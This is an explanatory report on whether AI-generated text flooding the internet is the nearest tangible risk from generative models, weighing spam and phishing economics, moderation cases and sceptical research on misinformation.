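# Whether AI-generated text flooding the internet is the nearest tangible risk from generative models

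## What the claim says

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Since 2019, researchers, journalists and some of the companies that build these systems have warned about the ones that generate text. These models let anyone produce more text than any human workforce could, and send it to websites, review pages, scientific journals and public offices. The claim is that this flood of text is the nearest tangible risk from generative models. Some writers accept the claim. Others reply that the harm is smaller than it looks, that graver dangers from AI should come first, or that the flood matters mainly because it makes other dangers harder to handle. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people mean by "nearest" and "tangible".

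### How a model writes, and what a page costs

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It takes a passage divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), calculates a probability for every token that could come next, adds one of the likelier ones to the passage and repeats. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer runs a huge quantity of human writing through the program and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the actual next token well. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes training GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The basic procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Developers have since added further training, for instance in following instructions,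 and such mistakes are now much rarer.

Training a model is expensive, but the developer pays for it once, and each additional page costs only the computing time for its tokens. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) listed prices for low-cost models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all of which charged 50 cents per million tokens of output. A page of 1,000 English words is about 1,300 tokens, so it costs about seven hundredths of a cent, and a million such pages cost about $650. Paying a person $15 an hour to write the same page in an hour would cost about 20,000 times as much. Willison points out that many models first write out intermediate reasoning that the customer also pays for, so the price per token somewhat understates the cost. Even if this made a page ten times as expensive, it would cost less than a cent.

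Getting people to read the page is harder than producing it. It needs a website, a place in search results or an account that people follow, and readers have no more time than before. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), a Columbia University report on a meeting of 20 specialists, argues that the problem arises because production costs have fallen to almost nothing while human attention and institutions' filters have stayed limited.

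### Terms

In this report, AI-generated text is text that a language model wrote with little or no human editing, such as a thousand product reviews produced from a single instruction. AI-assisted text is the joint work of a person and a model, such as a scientist's abstract that a chatbot has put into better English. It includes human drafts that a model has substantially rewritten. "The flood" means the rapid growth of both kinds of text, on the internet and in the inboxes of institutions.

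Slop is a narrower category than AI-generated text. Merriam-Webster, which made it the word of the year for 2025, defines it as low-quality content made with AI, usually in quantity (Furman, 2025, *The word of the year is 'slop,' Merriam-Webster says*). Weedon and colleagues found no consensus definition among specialists, and the most stubborn disagreements at their meeting were about concepts rather than facts. They also describe an experiment in which Chantal Shaib and colleagues at Northeastern University asked professional editors to mark up news articles and answers to questions. The editors' judgments of what was slop were partly a matter of taste, but they consistently tracked how useful, accurate and well written a text was. Automated tools could not reliably reproduce those judgments. Counting machine-written pages therefore doesn't measure the amount of slop, because some of those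 pages may be good.

Spam, which is older than slop, consists of unsolicited messages or pages that people or machines send out in bulk, usually for money. In *Flooding The Zone With Shit* (2023), the engineer David Rosenthal traces commercial spam to Usenet, a network of discussion groups, from which it spread to e-mail. Slop is not always spam, because many people choose to follow accounts that post it.

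To measure how much text machines write, researchers mostly rely on detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether a model wrote a text. A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it correctly flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Even a low false-positive rate can cause many errors when most of the texts are human-written. Suppose a university collects 10,000 essays, of which models wrote 500. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% will flag 475 of the 500 machine-written essays and 475 of the 9,500 human-written ones. Half of the flags are wrong, and counting them would put the machine-written share at 9.5% when it is really 5%. OpenAI recognized this problem in August 2019, when it judged that a detector would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9% for real use.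 Detectors at the time had accuracies in the low to mid 90s.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are common examples, and some researchers add AI systems that escape human control.

### "Nearest" and "tangible"

The "nearest" risk could mean the harm that arrives first, the most probable harm, or the harm that most deserves effort now, and these can differ. Suppose a town has potholes and an old dam. Potholes open every winter. The dam has a one in 200 chance of failing in any given year, and its failure would cost a billion dollars. The potholes are nearest by date and by probability. But if the council has a million dollars to spend, the dam deserves it more. Spending the money on the roads would prevent two million dollars of damage to cars. Spending it on the dam would cut the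 yearly chance of failure to one in 1,000, a reduction of 0.004, which would prevent an average of four million dollars of damage a year.

The risk that is nearest in time may also be less likely than a later one. A harm with a 10% chance of happening next month would come before a harm with a 90% chance of happening in 2030, but it is much less likely to happen.

The town has engineers who can estimate the odds that the dam will fail. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so people who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree completely about which numbers to put into it. Many also switch from one reading to another without saying so. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) are more explicit than most. They reasoned that most people who feared runaway AI thought it some way off and dependent on an unpredictable scientific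 advance. Other AI harms were already happening, and society could start reducing them at once, so those should have priority. This argument moves from the first reading to the third, which requires more than one harm arriving before the other. The early harm must also be serious, work on it must achieve something, and work on the later danger must be able to wait. The judgement that runaway AI was far off dates from May 2023, and it is the step that progress in AI could most easily overturn.

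A risk is tangible if we can point to its harm, such as a victim, a loss somebody has suffered, or a service that has stopped working. In 2023, board members of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, used the word in The Conversation's *Let’s focus on AI’s tangible risks* to distinguish the documented problems of existing systems from hypothetical ones. Their list of ten problems includes the spread of false information, discrimination, the exploitation of workers who label data, lost jobs, and models that invent believable falsehoods, but it does not include the volume of AI-generated text.

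Publishing a large number of pages is not in itself a harm in this sense. If a machine puts up a million articles that nobody opens, the damage is some wasted electricity and storage. Rosenthal's memory of Usenet, decades before language models could write a usable paragraph, comes closer to a harm of this kind. One newsgroup had been a valuable way to reach the other early users of a piece of software Rosenthal was working on. As the number of messages grew, the useful ones became so hard to find that reading the group was a waste of time. People lost a service they had relied on because of volume alone, without anyone having to believe anything false.

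### From GPT-2 to the dispute of 2023

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, one of the first models that could write a coherent page. Fearing bulk misuse, the company withheld the full model and published a much smaller one. It foresaw four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It said that such technologies were lowering the cost of fake content, and that the public would have to become more sceptical of what it read online.

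OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest model to the largest, and studied the effects at each step. It published a model with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In the meantime, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had first picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make the model write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

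When OpenAI published the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no instance of anyone doing so. Sceptics can fairly count this as an early alarm that did not come true, but it is weak evidence about later models. OpenAI had withheld the strongest version for the previous nine months, and it estimated that GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample only about half the time, even on well-covered subjects such as Brexit. It also expected misuse to become more likely as the output became more reliable and coherent.

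OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview on November 30, 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). ChatGPT could hold a conversation and follow instructions, whereas GPT-2 only continued a passage that the user had begun. The launch was so quiet that many employees did not notice. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), some who did notice bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days.

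The argument over priorities broke out after the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023. The open letter, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The first of its four questions was whether to let machines fill "our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and the last was whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models, whose authors promptly objected. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of AI were "real and present" and came from the people and companies that deploy the systems. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign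 citing their research* that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have.

On May 30, a one-sentence statement placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had called a flood of false content an immediate concern that same month. The linguist Emily Bender, another of the 2021 authors, replied on Twitter that talk of monsters distracted from what the companies were already doing, including "pollution of the information ecosystem" (reported in Goudarzi, 2023). In June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* similarly argued that doomsday talk spurs nations to race for AI, which helps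 technology firms attract investment and fend off regulation, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

Both camps counted polluted information among the risks of AI. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, named misinformation among the "immediate AI risks" in the press release that announced the extinction statement. The camps disagreed about how much attention such harms should get compared with a catastrophe that had not happened, and about whether attention to one came at the expense of the other. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, thought it didn't have to, because work on present problems could help prevent the later ones.

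### Four positions and the questions between them

People who put the flood first argue that it already harms identifiable people and institutions, and that it deserves effort before dangers that are still only forecast. Those who think the risk is overstated say that most machine-written text goes unread or replaces human writing that was no better, and that people and platforms will adapt as they did to spam. A third group thinks other dangers from AI, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, are so much graver that they should come first even if they arrive later or may never arrive. Rosenthal holds a fourth view, that the flood does its worst harm indirectly, by wrecking the informed public debate a society needs to deal with pandemics, climate change, authoritarian governments and AI itself.

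Values account for some of this, above all how much weight to give a small chance of an enormous loss. The rest depends on matters of fact:

- How much of the web do machines write? The share of all pages, old and new, can be low while the share of new pages is high, because the web still holds decades of earlier writing.
- How much of it do people see? If exposure is slight, the case that the flood is overstated becomes much stronger, however many pages there are.
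- What happens to journals, courts, employers and other institutions that accept text from strangers? They used to have the protection of friction, the effort that writing took, which kept the number of submissions down.
- Does the flood leave people believing false things, or doubting true ones? Rosenthal's view needs at least one of these effects to be large, and a remedy for the first could easily make the second worse.
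- Does it spoil the data for later models? Developers train on text from the web, and a growing part of that text is the output of earlier models.
- Can detectors, filters, labels, fees or laws contain it, and what would they cost honest writers? A harm that a cheap filter can stop may well arrive first and still need little further effort.

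## The case that the flood comes first

On December 12, 2022, twelve days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that such systems "pose a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society". He gave three reasons in *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (2022): language models make many errors of fact and reasoning, anyone can automate them to produce misinformation in enormous quantities, and they cost almost nothing to run. Russian troll farms, whose paid staff post under false names, had spent more than $1 million a month during the 2016 American election. By late 2022, according to Marcus, a propagandist could buy a custom-trained model outright for less than $500,000.

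The comparison is a little unfair, because a model only writes the text, while a troll farm also has to run accounts and find an audience. But the price has dropped further, as Marcus expected. Propagandists no longer need to own a model, since they can buy a page of text for less than a tenth of a cent.

Errors do little to hinder this use. Marcus cited a 2016 report by RAND, a research organisation, on Russia's "firehose" of propaganda, which relies on volume and aims to leave people unsure what they can trust. Contradictory output still serves that aim. More accurate models would not remove the danger, because a propagandist can ask an accurate model for falsehoods.

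In *Prepare for the Textpocalypse* (2023), Matthew Kirschenbaum, a professor of English and digital studies at the University of Maryland, imagined so much machine-written text that people could no longer communicate reliably in any digital setting. This would not require a propagandist. Somebody could set up a program to query a model repeatedly and publish every answer, and later models would then be trained on the results. Kirschenbaum called this "gray goo" for the written word, after the old fear of tiny machines that copy themselves until they smother everything. Automated flooding had already happened on a small scale in June 2022, when a modified version of GPT-J, a freely available model, posted 15,000 mostly toxic messages on the message board 4chan in 24 hours. Kirschenbaum later told The Scholarly Kitchen, in *Textpocalypse* (2023), that the flood would be personalised as well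 as vast, because the machines read as well as write.

Geoffrey Hinton brought the worry to a much larger audience on May 1, 2023, when the New York Times published an interview about his departure from Google. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that one of his main concerns was that easy access to text and image generators would lead to more fake content, until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". The Irish Examiner's *'Godfather of Artificial Intelligence' quits Google* described this as his concern "in the short term". Hinton was worried about photos and videos as well as text, so evidence about text alone tests only part of his claim.

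### When a bulk message pays

These warnings rest on a calculation that every spammer has to make. Let *p* be the share of recipients who respond, *v* the revenue from each response, and *c* the cost of writing and sending one message. The average message brings in *p* × *v*, so spam makes a profit only when *p* is greater than *c* / *v*.

Suppose, for illustration, that each response to a message campaign is worth $50. If a person paid $15 an hour spends eight minutes on each message, it costs $2, and the campaign makes money only if more than one recipient in 25 responds. If a model writes each message for $0.002, the campaign makes money if more than one in 25,000 responds, even though the offer is no better and the recipients are no more gullible.

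The lower cost is realistic, at least for the writing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested five models on spear phishing (phishing messages tailored to a particular person) and found that each e-mail cost between $0.002 and $0.004 to generate. The sender also needs addresses, unblocked accounts and a website to link to. If these added one cent per message in the example above, the break-even response rate would rise to 0.024%, six times higher but still far below 4%. Delivery would then be the main expense, so a platform would have to raise that cost to make spam unprofitable.

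Start-up costs give the sender a reason to aim for volume. Suppose the software costs $1,000 to set up and one recipient in 10,000 responds, earning the sender $50. Each message then earns half a cent on average and costs a fifth of a cent, so the sender recovers the $1,000 after about 333,000 messages and profits from further volume. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) calculates that automated phishing almost always pays better than traditional methods if the attacker can recover the cost of development, and that automation can raise profitability by up to 50 times when the audience is large.

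These calculations depend on people responding to machine-written text. Heiding and colleagues sent e-mails to 101 volunteers, and 54% of those who received a message researched and written by a model clicked on its link. Messages by human experts did equally well, while 12% of recipients clicked on links in ordinary phishing e-mails. Each group had only about 25 people, who had signed up expecting marketing e-mails, and clicking a link does not mean someone would pay, so similar rates should not be expected from ordinary inboxes. But the trial suggests that a cheap message need not be less effective, whereas spammers used to have to choose between a generic message for everyone and a careful one for a few valuable targets.

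### What it costs to read

The cost of human reading has not fallen in the same way. If an editor, clerk or moderator gives each of 10,000 texts one minute, the job takes 167 hours, which is more than four working weeks. At $15 an hour, reading the texts costs $2,500, while writing them cost $20. The sender does not pay the $2,500, so has no financial reason to care about it.

Spam did far more financial damage than it earned long before language models. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million. That is about $100 of damage for every dollar of revenue. The true ratio was probably higher, because the revenue figure was worldwide but the damage figure covered only America. The paper also notes that the damage would have been much greater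 if firms had not invested in filters. The fact that most slop earns very little therefore does not show that it does little harm.

*AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, applies the same reasoning to institutions that relied on the difficulty of writing to limit what they received. Its examples include courts, lawmakers' offices, academic journals, newspapers' letters pages and the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which stopped accepting stories for a time in 2023. In each case, the people receiving the text cannot keep up with the volume.

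Schneier and Sanders object to only some of the extra letters, though. Rich people have always been able to hire someone to put their views into good prose, and a model now gives the same help to a citizen who wants to write to a legislator. They object when a lobbyist uses a model to pass off a hundred letters as the opinions of a hundred people, but a legislator's office has to read both kinds of letter.

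### Why the old filters miss it

Spam filters have long relied on bulk messages resembling each other. A spammer would write one advertisement and send it to a million addresses, perhaps with a different name at the top. Once a few recipients reported it, a filter could store a fingerprint of the wording and block the remaining copies. Other filters learned which words and misspellings were typical of spam.

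Language models weaken both methods. A model normally picks each token partly by chance, so a single instruction can produce a million different wordings, and reporting one does little to help a filter recognise the next. The messages are also spelled correctly, and the model can adapt each one to the place where it will appear.

Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer who helps moderate a small server on the social network Mastodon, saw how well this can work. The server has about 600 members, queer people interested in leather and kink, and applicants must write a sentence or two about their connection to the subject. Kingsbury writes in *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* (2025) that this requirement had kept out all but a handful of spammers in almost six years. Then an account called "mrfr" submitted an application that named specific interests and mentioned consent, as a real member's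 might. Kingsbury thought it read slightly like machine writing, but approved it because some real applicants write like that too. A few hours later the account posted an advertisement for market research on graphene batteries.

Accounts with the same name had applied to other servers, each time with a personality suited to the server. One claimed to be a car enthusiast, and another told a server called ni.hil.ist that it appreciated irony and "existential reflection". One of the servers had seven users. It would make little business sense to pay a person to study a community that small and write a convincing application, but a model can do it for a fraction of a cent, so it hardly matters how few people see the result. Kingsbury could not prove that a model wrote these applications, but inferred it partly from their style and partly from these economics.

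The accounts could be linked to one campaign by their shared name, their links to the same website and their connections from India, where Kingsbury's server has few members, but not by their wording. A more careful spammer could avoid all three signs. Kingsbury points out that such attacks only need to work often enough to cover their cost, whereas a moderator who wrongly rejects a real applicant may cut that person off from the only community of its kind they can reach. Kingsbury expects forums like this one to become untenable, perhaps within five or ten years. That is one moderator's forecast, prompted by one rather clumsy campaign, but it concerns small, volunteer-run forums that cannot afford a security team.

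The main weakness in the claim that reading will remain slow is that readers can use models too. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to judge whether e-mails were suspicious. It caught 97% of 363 phishing e-mails and flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a program that wrongly flagged one legitimate e-mail in ten would still have about a 15% chance of passing all 18. Phishing is also easier to filter because it tries to get the reader to click on something, whereas a short story or a membership application contains no unusual request. Heiding and colleagues concluded that models strengthen attackers' incentives far more than they help defenders. Even so, a good automatic filter could cut the 167 hours drastically. People would still have to spend time on doubtful cases, and the filter would harm the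 honest people it turned away.

### An ordinary motive

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it worried mostly about malicious actors. The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel argued in 2024, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Here lies the internet, murdered by generative AI*, that the company should have worried about its users. Hoel had found "workbooks" for his own latest book on sale at Amazon for $9.99. Somebody had apparently fed the manuscript to a model and not checked the nonsensical summaries it produced. The process costs a few cents, so a single careless buyer makes it profitable. Hoel expected many small decisions like this to turn the internet into "a garbage dump" without anybody intending it.

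Established companies had the same incentive as the anonymous sellers. The news site Futurism found that Sports Illustrated had published articles under the names of writers who did not exist, with AI-generated portraits. One article warned that volleyball is hard to get into without a ball to practise with. Hoel concluded that AI was replacing writers because it was much cheaper, not because it was better, as people had feared.

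In an early 2023 post for Communications of the ACM, Marcus had described how such pages make money. For about a year, a ring of fake websites had claimed that the actor Mayim Bialek was selling cannabis-based sweets. Bialek publicly denied it in March 2022, but many of the sites were still up eleven months later. They sold real advertisements, and they linked to one another because search engines treat links as a sign that a site is worth visiting. Content farms, which mass-produce cheap articles for advertising revenue, had long paid people to do this kind of work. Marcus predicted that their owners would switch to language models and "won't care about the errors". He did not know whether a model had written any of the Bialek pages, so the hoax is evidence of the motive for using models this way, but not that anyone had done so.

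Hoel compares the result to the tragedy of the commons, an idea that the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. Each herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps all the profit from it, while everyone shares the damage to the grass, so the herders keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Similarly, a publisher of slop keeps the advertising money and leaves everyone else with slightly worse search results. One publisher holding back would achieve almost nothing, so Hoel wants a law, a "Clean Internet Act" like America's Clean Air Act.

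The comparison to a shared pasture is not exact, because much of the internet has an owner. Marcus thought that rings of machine-written sites might become the biggest threat Google ever faces, since a search engine that returns rubbish is worthless. If he is right, Google has a strong reason to keep those sites out of its results, and it has plenty of money to spend on doing so. Kingsbury's server and most other open websites have no such protector.

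### The argument as a whole

Put together, the case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The means exist. Anyone can produce fluent, varied text in bulk for a fraction of a cent per page.
2. The motive is ordinary profit, so the flood does not depend on terrorists or hostile states.
3. No further advance in AI is needed.
4. The harm has begun.

Therefore, the flood is the nearest tangible risk from generative models.

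Published prices alone show that the means to flood the internet with AI-generated text exist. Schneier and Sanders add that capable models now run on a laptop, so no company or government could withdraw them.

The profit motive is less secure because it lasts only as long as people see the text and some of them respond. If search engines and platforms bury machine-written pages, the response rate may fall so low that even $0.002 is too much to pay, and the commercial part of the flood should shrink. Measuring how often people see the text therefore tests this premise much better than counting pages. It would be less useful for studying propaganda or mischief, which people can keep producing at a loss.

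Flooding the internet with AI-generated text already required no further advance when Marcus made the case in 2022, though models were much worse than today's. But this distinguishes the flood from other dangers only while those dangers still require better models.

Some harm has clearly begun. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had to ban answers from ChatGPT within days of its release, and Kingsbury's server lost a test that had worked for years. These harms are much smaller than the ones in the warnings. Junk workbooks are on sale, but people can still communicate online, and the torn "fabric of society" Marcus wrote about was a forecast. Linking the two would take evidence that institutions are failing under the load or that large numbers of people no longer know what to believe. In Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert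 says* (2023), Marcus worried that digital manipulation would make the 2024 election a "train wreck". That prediction has a date, so what happened in the election can count for or against the larger claim.

If the premises hold, they support the conclusion when "nearest" means the harm that arrives first. They also support it when "nearest" means the most probable harm, provided that small harms count, because a harm that has already happened is certain. They do not show that the flood most deserves effort now, because none of them compares it with other dangers. Hinton, the best-known person to warn of the flood, thought that it would come first but that something much worse might follow soon after. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that two days after the New York Times interview appeared, Hinton told a conference that AI was an "existential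 threat", and a relatively imminent one.

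## The case that the flood is overstated

Critics of warnings about the flood focus on how much a person can read, while the warnings are usually based on how much text a machine can write. Someone who spends half an hour a day on the news reads perhaps 7,000 words in that time, no matter how many new pages appear online.

The flood could change what people read, but how much depends on how they find it. Suppose the web has ten sound pages on a subject for every bad one, and the number of bad pages then grows a hundredfold. The share of bad pages would rise from 9% to 91% for a reader who picked pages at random, while a reader who visits the same three news sites every morning would notice no change. Real readers fall somewhere in between, and critics of the flood argument think most of them are close to the second.

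### Supply and demand

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that three fears about generative AI are overstated: that it will increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to individual readers.

More supply changes what people read only if they want more misinformation than they can already find, and Simon and colleagues saw no such shortage. Misinformation is plentiful and rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it, while a small, vocal group consumes most of it. These people differ from other users in distrusting institutions or being strongly partisan, but they have no special access to misinformation. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find in different countries, but more popular in the more corrupt ones.

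The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2023 that one journalist, Alex Berenson, had already written more against Covid vaccines than most people would ever read, and that most people had seen at most one or two of his pieces. Alexander argued that a million AI writers like Berenson would not change what the media cover or where people look. They could tailor the argument to parents, pensioners, liberals and conservatives, but human writers were already doing that, and Alexander thought further tailoring would soon add little.

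According to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, a propaganda site has since used AI to publish more articles on more topics, and readers in a study found them as credible as the earlier ones. Mass-produced propaganda therefore won't necessarily be easy to recognize. But this finding does not show whether the extra articles attracted more readers, which was the issue Simon and colleagues raised.

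Their argument is strongest for falsehoods that people go looking for, but much slop relies on demand for something else. Whoever bought one of the junk workbooks for Erik Hoel's book presumably wanted a competent summary. The seller only needed the workbook to appear when someone searched for the title, so this part of the dispute depends on how search engines rank pages.

Simon and colleagues pointed out that propagandists could already use tools such as Photoshop to make their work look more professional, and often didn't bother. Polished text may seem less authentic or be harder to follow. Reliable publishers can also use generative models to improve their own work. Because people consume much more reliable content than misinformation, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content for the net effect to favor misinformation.

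Tipping the balance is a demanding test, though. A reader might see one misleading article for every 50 reliable ones. If misleading articles became twice as appealing and reliable ones stayed the same, the misleading share of this person's reading would rise from about 2% to about 4%. Most of that reading would still be reliable, but the reader would be seeing nearly twice as much misinformation. The 20-to-100 figure is good evidence against Hinton's fear that the average person will no longer know what is true, but weaker evidence against the claim that the harm is growing.

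Simon and colleagues doubted that personalisation would help propagandists much either. Generative AI doesn't improve the systems that deliver a message to a chosen person, and studies of political advertising mostly find that tailoring has small effects that vary with the context. They also argued that models had no direct information about individual users. That argument is weaker now, because a model in the phishing trial by Heiding and colleagues researched its targets before writing to them. But the evidence that political persuasion is difficult doesn't depend on that argument.

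Simon and colleagues drew mostly on research in rich democracies with competitive media, and said the effects could be worse elsewhere. They also thought exaggerated warnings are themselves harmful because they lower trust in accurate news. *Don't Panic Yet*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's later review of the 2024 elections, raises a similar worry about trust in democracy.

### Lower costs and new abilities

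The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached much the same view in June 2023 by asking what a criminal or propagandist could now do that was impossible before. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, they concluded that generative AI had made very little newly possible for disinformation (falsehoods spread deliberately). Their summary, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, describes the change as "a cost reduction, not new capabilities". Getting a falsehood into people's feeds had always cost far more than making it up, and generative AI did not lower that cost.

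Kapoor and Narayanan illustrated this with a hoax from the previous month, in which an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a brief dip in the stock market. The picture was poor, with fence bars that blurred into one another, and an old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well. The hoax succeeded because the account that posted it had a blue check mark, which made it look like a news organisation. Several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers then passed it on. Kapoor and Narayanan blamed Twitter for making verification cheap and easy to get.

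They were also unimpressed by machine-written phishing. Studies tend to count a click as a success, but browsers have warned people about phishing sites since the mid-2000s, and mail filters check the sender and the link as well as the wording. This is a fair objection to the 54% click rate Heiding and colleagues found.

Yet a large enough fall in cost can create a new ability. Nobody would have paid a person to write the application that reached a Mastodon server with seven users, so to the moderator it looks like a new kind of attack. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) accepts that attempts to fool voters with invented events were rarer in 2024 than researchers had expected, and that social context still limits how far content spreads. But it argues that the main risk is efficiency: material that is harder to detect, in more languages and formats, against which existing social defences "provide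 little restraint".

Distribution may also become easier. Weedon and colleagues observe that opportunities to distribute synthetic content have expanded while the cost of making it has fallen. The Pentagon hoax fits that observation rather well, since one company's policy change had made it easier to reach people. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that the remedy is to fix the platform, and that detecting AI-generated text would not have helped.

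Kapoor and Narayanan took some malicious uses seriously. The ability to fake intimate images and clone voices was new, or nearly so, and both uses hurt people without needing a large audience. One employee sent €220,000 to a fraudster who had imitated the boss's voice. Kapoor and Narayanan feared that the fixation on disinformation was drawing attention away from such victims.

### Bots that pose as friends

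Alexander took seriously a more sophisticated threat, in which chatbots approach people online and answer their objections one by one, or even befriend them for months and slip in occasional propaganda. He expected this to happen rarely or not at all.

One reason was that people already screen strangers. As a well-known blogger, Alexander constantly heard from people who feigned friendship to win him over to something, and he ignored nearly all of them. He listened to people he knew, people his acquaintances vouched for, and people who had said something original. Ordinary users do much the same by gathering in small communities with their own jargon. "mrfr" got into one such community, Kyle Kingsbury's Mastodon server, but within hours it posted its advertisement, which gave it away.

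People also use style to decide what to read. In May 2026 Willison quoted the investor Paul Graham, who said he had never knowingly finished reading an e-mail "signed by a human but written by AI" and that he found such messages dishonest.

If social filters failed, Alexander expected companies to add technical ones, such as proof of identity or a small fee for each account. A propagandist could pay for one account but not for thousands, and a single account that wrote to thousands of strangers would attract a moderator's attention. Platforms had not needed such measures yet, he thought, but would adopt them once bots started to drive users away. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that Substack, a newsletter platform, has since taken a step in this direction by making a deal with the detector company Pangram to let readers scan posts for machine writing. Alexander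 worried more that companies and governments would use bots as a pretext for taking away people's privacy.

He also thought that fear of a backlash would restrain respectable organisations, because a person who discovered that a friend of a year's standing was a soft-drink company's chatbot would never buy the drink again. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a similar reaction in an experiment with 3,600 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read about political campaigners who wanted to talk to them, and rated the approach less acceptable, and the organisation behind it less trustworthy, if the campaigner was a chatbot. The description openly said it was a chatbot, so the experiment did not measure how people react to being deceived, and that reaction would probably be stronger. But a backlash only deters senders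 with a reputation to protect, which a fraud ring doesn't have, and a foreign government can deny involvement.

Alexander expected most of the bots to serve fraud rings. People seldom change their minds about communism or vaccines, even when friends press them, but a cryptocurrency scam promoted by a bot, like other spam, can profit from only a few victims. This is only partly reassuring, because it makes the flood less of a threat to democracy but more of a threat to people's savings.

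### The establishment's advantage

Alexander noted that everyone pictured bots spreading fringe views, even though governments, large companies and the political mainstream would have more money, more supporters and better models. He thought people were neglecting the danger that these groups would use bots to entrench official opinion and drown out dissent, above all in China, where the state already paid people to post propaganda.

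The philosopher Dan Williams built a fuller argument around this point in a 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Williams denied that online disinformation had caused the political troubles people blame on it, arguing that false and simplistic beliefs are as old as politics and that those who consume the most disinformation mostly distrusted the establishment already. Williams also argued that people are hard to persuade. They discount claims that conflict with their beliefs, they need to trust the source, and they drop a surprising story if the BBC does not confirm it. An acquaintance who worried about AI and elections saw the point when Williams asked whether AI might trick her into voting Conservative.

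His third argument was about competition for an audience. The median YouTube video has forty views and no likes, and a new source of disinformation would have to win people away from established outlets, all of which would gain from exposing its mistakes. Finally, he argued that the establishment could use AI more effectively than anti-establishment propagandists could.

This last step is the weakest, because propaganda from one side doesn't cancel propaganda from the other if different people read them, and bots competing on both sides would add to the flood whichever side won. Williams did regard establishment propaganda as a real danger, and has since developed a more hopeful version of the idea. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him as calling language models "a technocratising force" that moves influence back towards experts after social media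 had moved it away.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (Nyhan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a recent academic statement of the sceptical view, argues that most people will keep reading little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce. It makes two exceptions. AI helps groups that previously lacked the staff to produce or monitor content, and governments that control its development may build their preferred narratives into the models.

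### Predictions for 2030

Alexander attached probabilities to his forecasts, which makes them unusually easy to check.

| Prediction for 2030 | Probability he gave in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of his readers will say that a good friend of over a month was, or very likely was, secretly a chatbot | 95% |
| His readers' median estimate of the share of secret chatbots among the people they follow on Twitter will be 5% or less | 85% |
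| The same estimate will be 1% or less | 60% |
| AI will be unable to write posts as good as one at the 75th percentile of his own blog | 45% |
| Humans will write most of the top ten politics blogs on Substack | 90% |

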